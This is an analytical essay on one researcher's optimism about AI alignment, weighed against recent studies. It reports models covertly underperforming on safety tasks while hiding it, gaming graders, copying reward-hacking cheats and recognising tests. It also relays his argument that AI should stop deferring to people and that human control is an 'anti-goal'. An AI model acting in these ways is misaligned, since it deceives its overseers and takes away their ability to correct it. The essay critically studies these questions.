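Dalrymple thinks too much training of the first kind turned OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, into "a pathological liar". He expects companies to avoid repeating the mistake because "a misaligned product doesn't sell".

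He also wants models to do more of the judging, including of their successors' training. He told Vals that this kind of self-improvement had brought Claude Opus 4.5 closer to goodness than more human-managed training had brought o3. The comparison is weak evidence because the models come from different companies and their training differed in many other ways.

### Moral realism and human control

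A model that keeps improving itself may also change its values. Dalrymple expects the changes to be mostly good because he is a moral realist, meaning he thinks some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes. In his view, a mind that starts close enough to the truth should get closer as it reflects, much as water from anywhere in a valley runs to the bottom. He calls the range of close-enough starting points a "basin" and thinks that learning from human writing puts models inside it.

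He compares morality to mathematics. Ancient Chinese and Babylonian mathematicians both worked out how to solve quadratic equations, because there was a right answer to find. He thinks cultures discovered honesty and cooperation in the same way, because groups that practised them grew richer and defended themselves better.

The comparison has a serious weakness. A group that cooperates well can also conquer its neighbours, so the habits that helped cultures survive are not necessarily good ones. Human cooperation also developed among people who needed one another, and a very capable AI system may not need people.

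Dalrymple's full theory starts from the claim that every logically consistent universe exists. Minds in different universes can't communicate, but they can simulate one another and choose which kinds of life to simulate. He expects them to settle on the same policy, because each can work out what the others would find obvious. In his view, the right way to live is whatever the largest coalition of such minds favours. They can't threaten each other, so he thinks their policy must benefit everyone and value diversity.

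A commenter on the conversation with Vals called this theory "a promissory note" and asked whether such a coalition would be compatible with human flourishing in the near term. Someone can reject the theory and still believe that training on human writing makes models kinder. But without some form of moral realism, there is much less reason to expect that kindness to last through many rounds of self-improvement.

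Dalrymple thinks moral realism is also his biggest disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about the dangers of superintelligence. As Dalrymple describes it, Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence could have almost any goal, so people have to make sure it keeps human goals. Dalrymple thinks that human values matter because they lead towards the truth, and that AI should eventually go beyond them.

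Dalrymple told Vals that he considers it an "anti-goal" for recognisably human systems to "maintain control" of the far future. He told The Cognitive Revolution that biological humans were certain to be gradually disempowered over about a century, and that this was not necessarily bad. He thinks people can live well without being in charge, and that they will voluntarily hand many decisions to AI because it will make better ones.

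Alfour objected to creating such powerful beings at all. He thinks it is wrong for one group to be able to compel another, even if the more powerful group means well, and that people should avoid creating that relationship if they can.

### Evidence he can't pass on

Dalrymple judges models mostly by talking to them. He discusses this work in the podcast *Have We Trained AI to Lie to Itself* (Harris, Raskin and Dalrymple, 2026), whose notes compare the work to being a therapist for AI. He told Alfour that existing tests measure goodness badly, but that someone with more than 1,000 hours of experience can get a good sense of a new model in about two hours.

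In July Dalrymple told The Cognitive Revolution that his evidence was so personal that he couldn't "even transfer" it. He said it would be wrong for listeners to change their minds because of his conviction, and suggested that they try similar conversations themselves.

Alfour doubts that such conversations are good evidence even for the person who has them. He argued that people who spend a long time with anything come to share its associations and tastes, whether or not they mean to. Dalrymple partly agreed, and said that if he had cared most about protecting his own judgement, he "would have stayed away from LLMs" (large language models).

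In the comments, Dalrymple advised people to learn to detect "increasingly subtle deceptions" and push back on them. Alfour replied that this could leave them with only the deceptions they couldn't detect. Dalrymple answered that he still noticed subtle deceptions every day, which he blamed on bad training. He said he could perceive a more truth-seeking character underneath.

That explanation could be right, but it makes his theory very hard to test, because he can credit a model's good behavior to its underlying character and blame any bad behavior on its training.

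Alfour also doubts that anyone has discovered what goodness is. If they had, he would expect them to be able to settle disputes about abortion, eugenics or who should hold power. Dalrymple pointed out that physicists disagree about how to combine their two best theories, yet few people conclude that there are no laws of physics. He predicted that by 2032 much of the confusion about classic moral dilemmas would have dissolved. People can at least check this prediction, though they may disagree about which dilemmas count as dissolved.

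His comparison with physics answers the objection that people disagree, but it does not show that AI has found the answer. Alfour's better argument is that much of human goodness comes from institutions. Most people would do terrible things with unlimited power, however well they talked about ethics, and courts and elections exist partly for that reason. How wisely a model talks is therefore poor evidence of how it would use power. Another commenter said that a model "may know what good means but not care".

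*An Explication of Alignment Optimism*, a short online essay, offers a less ambitious reason for hope. It suggests that people trust current models mostly because the models are too weak to seize power. On this view, AI may transform the economy while it is still fairly limited, which would give people time to use it for safety research. This argument fits METR's view that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk mainly because of their limited capabilities, but it gives no reason to expect more capable models to stay safe.

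### Would companies notice bad training?

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examined the kind of training Dalrymple distrusts. The study used versions of o3 from different stages of one training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. It tested whether the model was trying to do what people wanted or what its grader, the automated system that scored its work, would reward.

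These two aims usually lead to the same behaviour, so the researchers had to separate them. They made two copies of each version and trained them on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. They then gave both copies a task that could be finished only by breaking a promise to be honest.

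| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. This is good evidence for Dalrymple's claim that badly judged rewards can corrupt a model, and it comes from o3, the model he called a liar. But o3 is old by the standards of late 2026, and safety training might have reduced the effect.

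The result also weakens his evidence that newer models are good. A model that acts to win approval and is good at predicting what people admire would probably sound wise to Dalrymple even if it were not good. Højmark and colleagues found that some models recognised tests of this kind and chose the answer that would make them look aligned.

OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, published on 4 November 2026, reports that a much newer model, GPT-6 Astra, completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI presented coding work as safety research, and about 16% when it presented matched work as capabilities research. The model did not disclose to staff that it was doing worse. The older GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no gap.

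The drop was associated with Astra's ethical doubts about the work, which makes the case awkward for both sides. Some of the tasks involved teaching models to evade monitoring, and OpenAI thought it would arguably have been right to refuse many of them openly. Dalrymple wants AI to use its own moral judgement and refuse to do harm, but he also wants it to be honest, and Astra hid its reluctance by doing poor work. Even when a model's moral judgement is right, people can't trust it if it acts on that judgement secretly, because they can't correct its mistakes.

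The gap grew during reinforcement learning, as Dalrymple would expect, though OpenAI did not find the exact cause. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour. This is a problem for his argument that misaligned products don't sell, because customers can avoid a flaw only if they can see it. Obvious lying may well drive them away, but subtle sabotage could go undetected for a long time.

Other results for Astra support his optimism. OpenAI built a test based on the Hugging Face attack to see whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would attack something it had no permission to touch. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and that Astra never did. But Astra also showed much more awareness of being tested, and Transformer reports that Apollo Research thought this made its own tests of the model somewhat useless.

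### Would good AIs stick together?

Dalrymple expects some AI systems to go rogue whatever companies do. In July he told The Cognitive Revolution that aligned systems could protect people by forming a coalition. They could cooperate because they would have broadly the same goals, while each rogue system would have different ones. The proof tools ARIA is funding would help by letting members check each other's software without having to trust each other.

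A coalition could also contain failures among its own members. Dalrymple imagined 20 AIs working together, each with a one in 1,000 chance of turning against the group on any day. If they fail independently, the chance that exactly 11 of them, a bare majority, do so on the same day is:

184,756 × (10/11) × 0.001^11 × 0.999^9 ≈ 1.7 × 10^−28

That is effectively zero. But the chance that at least one of the 20 will turn within a year is about 99.9%. The coalition's safety therefore depends on whether the others follow.

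*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments that tested something similar with 20,111 AI agents. The agents worked on programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. They could act honestly, by submitting correct code that failed that test or by reporting the fault, or they could cheat by writing code to pass it, which the instructions forbade.

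Only 7% of agents using one OpenAI model cheated when they worked alone. When agents could see that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw them still cheated.

At that lower rate, if one member of a coalition of 20 cheats and the other 19 decide independently, there is about a 7% chance that at least ten of them will copy it. That is far too high for a group that is supposed to protect the world, although cheating on a programming test is much less serious than turning against people. Agents that talk to one another also may not decide independently.

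Some of Vaid's results also support Dalrymple's optimism. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Warnings from honest agents also reduced cheating by others. In one experiment where the cheat had no label, 61 of 80 agents cheated when they received no warning, 12 cheated after one warning from an honest teammate, and 2 cheated after two. Warnings worked much less well once the system had accepted the cheat, and 82% of agents still cheated after one.

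These results support his advice to build the coalition from different models, so that one company's mistake can't corrupt most of the members. He suggested between 5 and 31 centres of power. But the members would need to know which models to rely on, and that may vary by task. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than its OpenAI rival.

Dalrymple does not know how the coalition would start, and called this "a bit of a gap in my strategy". His best guess is an online platform where AI agents trade with each other and earn money for their owners. In July he thought an aligned coalition that could defend people was probably another year or two away.

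### Less optimistic estimates

Other experts who worry about the same kinds of training are much less confident that AI will turn out well. In November, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026). The table compares this with Dalrymple's estimates and the one Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave in September.

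| Person | Date | Estimate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dalrymple | 2022 | 70–79% | AI catastrophe |
| Dalrymple | January 2026 | 5–8% | AI catastrophe |
| Dalrymple | July 2026 | Under 5% | AI catastrophe |
| Hubinger | September 2026 | Over 10% | Human extinction within ten years |
| Christiano | November 2026 | "High", with no number | AI takeover within three years |

Hubinger's figure is at least twice Dalrymple's latest one, even though it covers only extinction within ten years. Christiano's view is harder to compare because he gave no number and people could survive a takeover.

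Christiano worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. This is very close to Dalrymple's own diagnosis of o3, but Dalrymple thinks the problem will mostly correct itself. Christiano has the better case on the evidence from November, because OpenAI's monitors missed most of the bad behaviour and its cause is still unknown.

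None of these numbers comes from a calculation that others could repeat. Even people who share many of Dalrymple's assumptions disagree with him. He told The Cognitive Revolution that Andrew Critch, a researcher with similar views on ethics, also put the figure in the 70s in 2022 and had since lowered it to "less than 50%". Labenz recalled Critch's estimate as at least ten times Dalrymple's.

### Does this contradict the interview?

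Most of what Dalrymple told the Guardian is compatible with his optimism. He called the situation "very high risk", and a small probability can still be a very high risk if the outcome is bad enough. If a catastrophe killed everyone, a 5% chance of it would mean about 410 million deaths on average:

0.05 × 8.2 billion = 410 million

The transition could also go badly without ending in catastrophe. In July he expected rogue AI, more damaging cyberattacks and a period that would be "probably bad for a lot of people".

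His warning about reliability is also consistent with his optimism. He told Vals that people could trust AI agents to "have their heart in the right place" without trusting them to "not make mistakes". He also told Alfour that he would not use them in critical systems without formal verification.

Dalrymple favours faster AI progress, although Guardian readers could reasonably have assumed from his warning that he wanted it to slow down. That same month, he told Alfour that "the only way out is through". He argued that existing models were already dangerous enough to do serious harm, so stopping would leave people exposed without the better AI they needed for defence. In July he told The Cognitive Revolution that if he could set one policy for everyone, he would pause for about 12 years and bring the risk down to roughly 2%. He supports faster progress instead because he doesn't expect countries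 to agree on a slowdown.

Dalrymple has not reconciled his views on control. He warned the Guardian that people could lose control, while he was telling Vals that lasting human control was the wrong goal. Both could be true if he fears that people will soon lose control to AI that doesn't deserve it, and hopes they will later hand it to AI that does. But by July he thought AI was already better than the average person at deciding what it should do, and that companies should stop training it to defer to people. That would begin the handover now, and he judges whether an AI is ready for it mainly through conversations that give him evidence he can't pass on.
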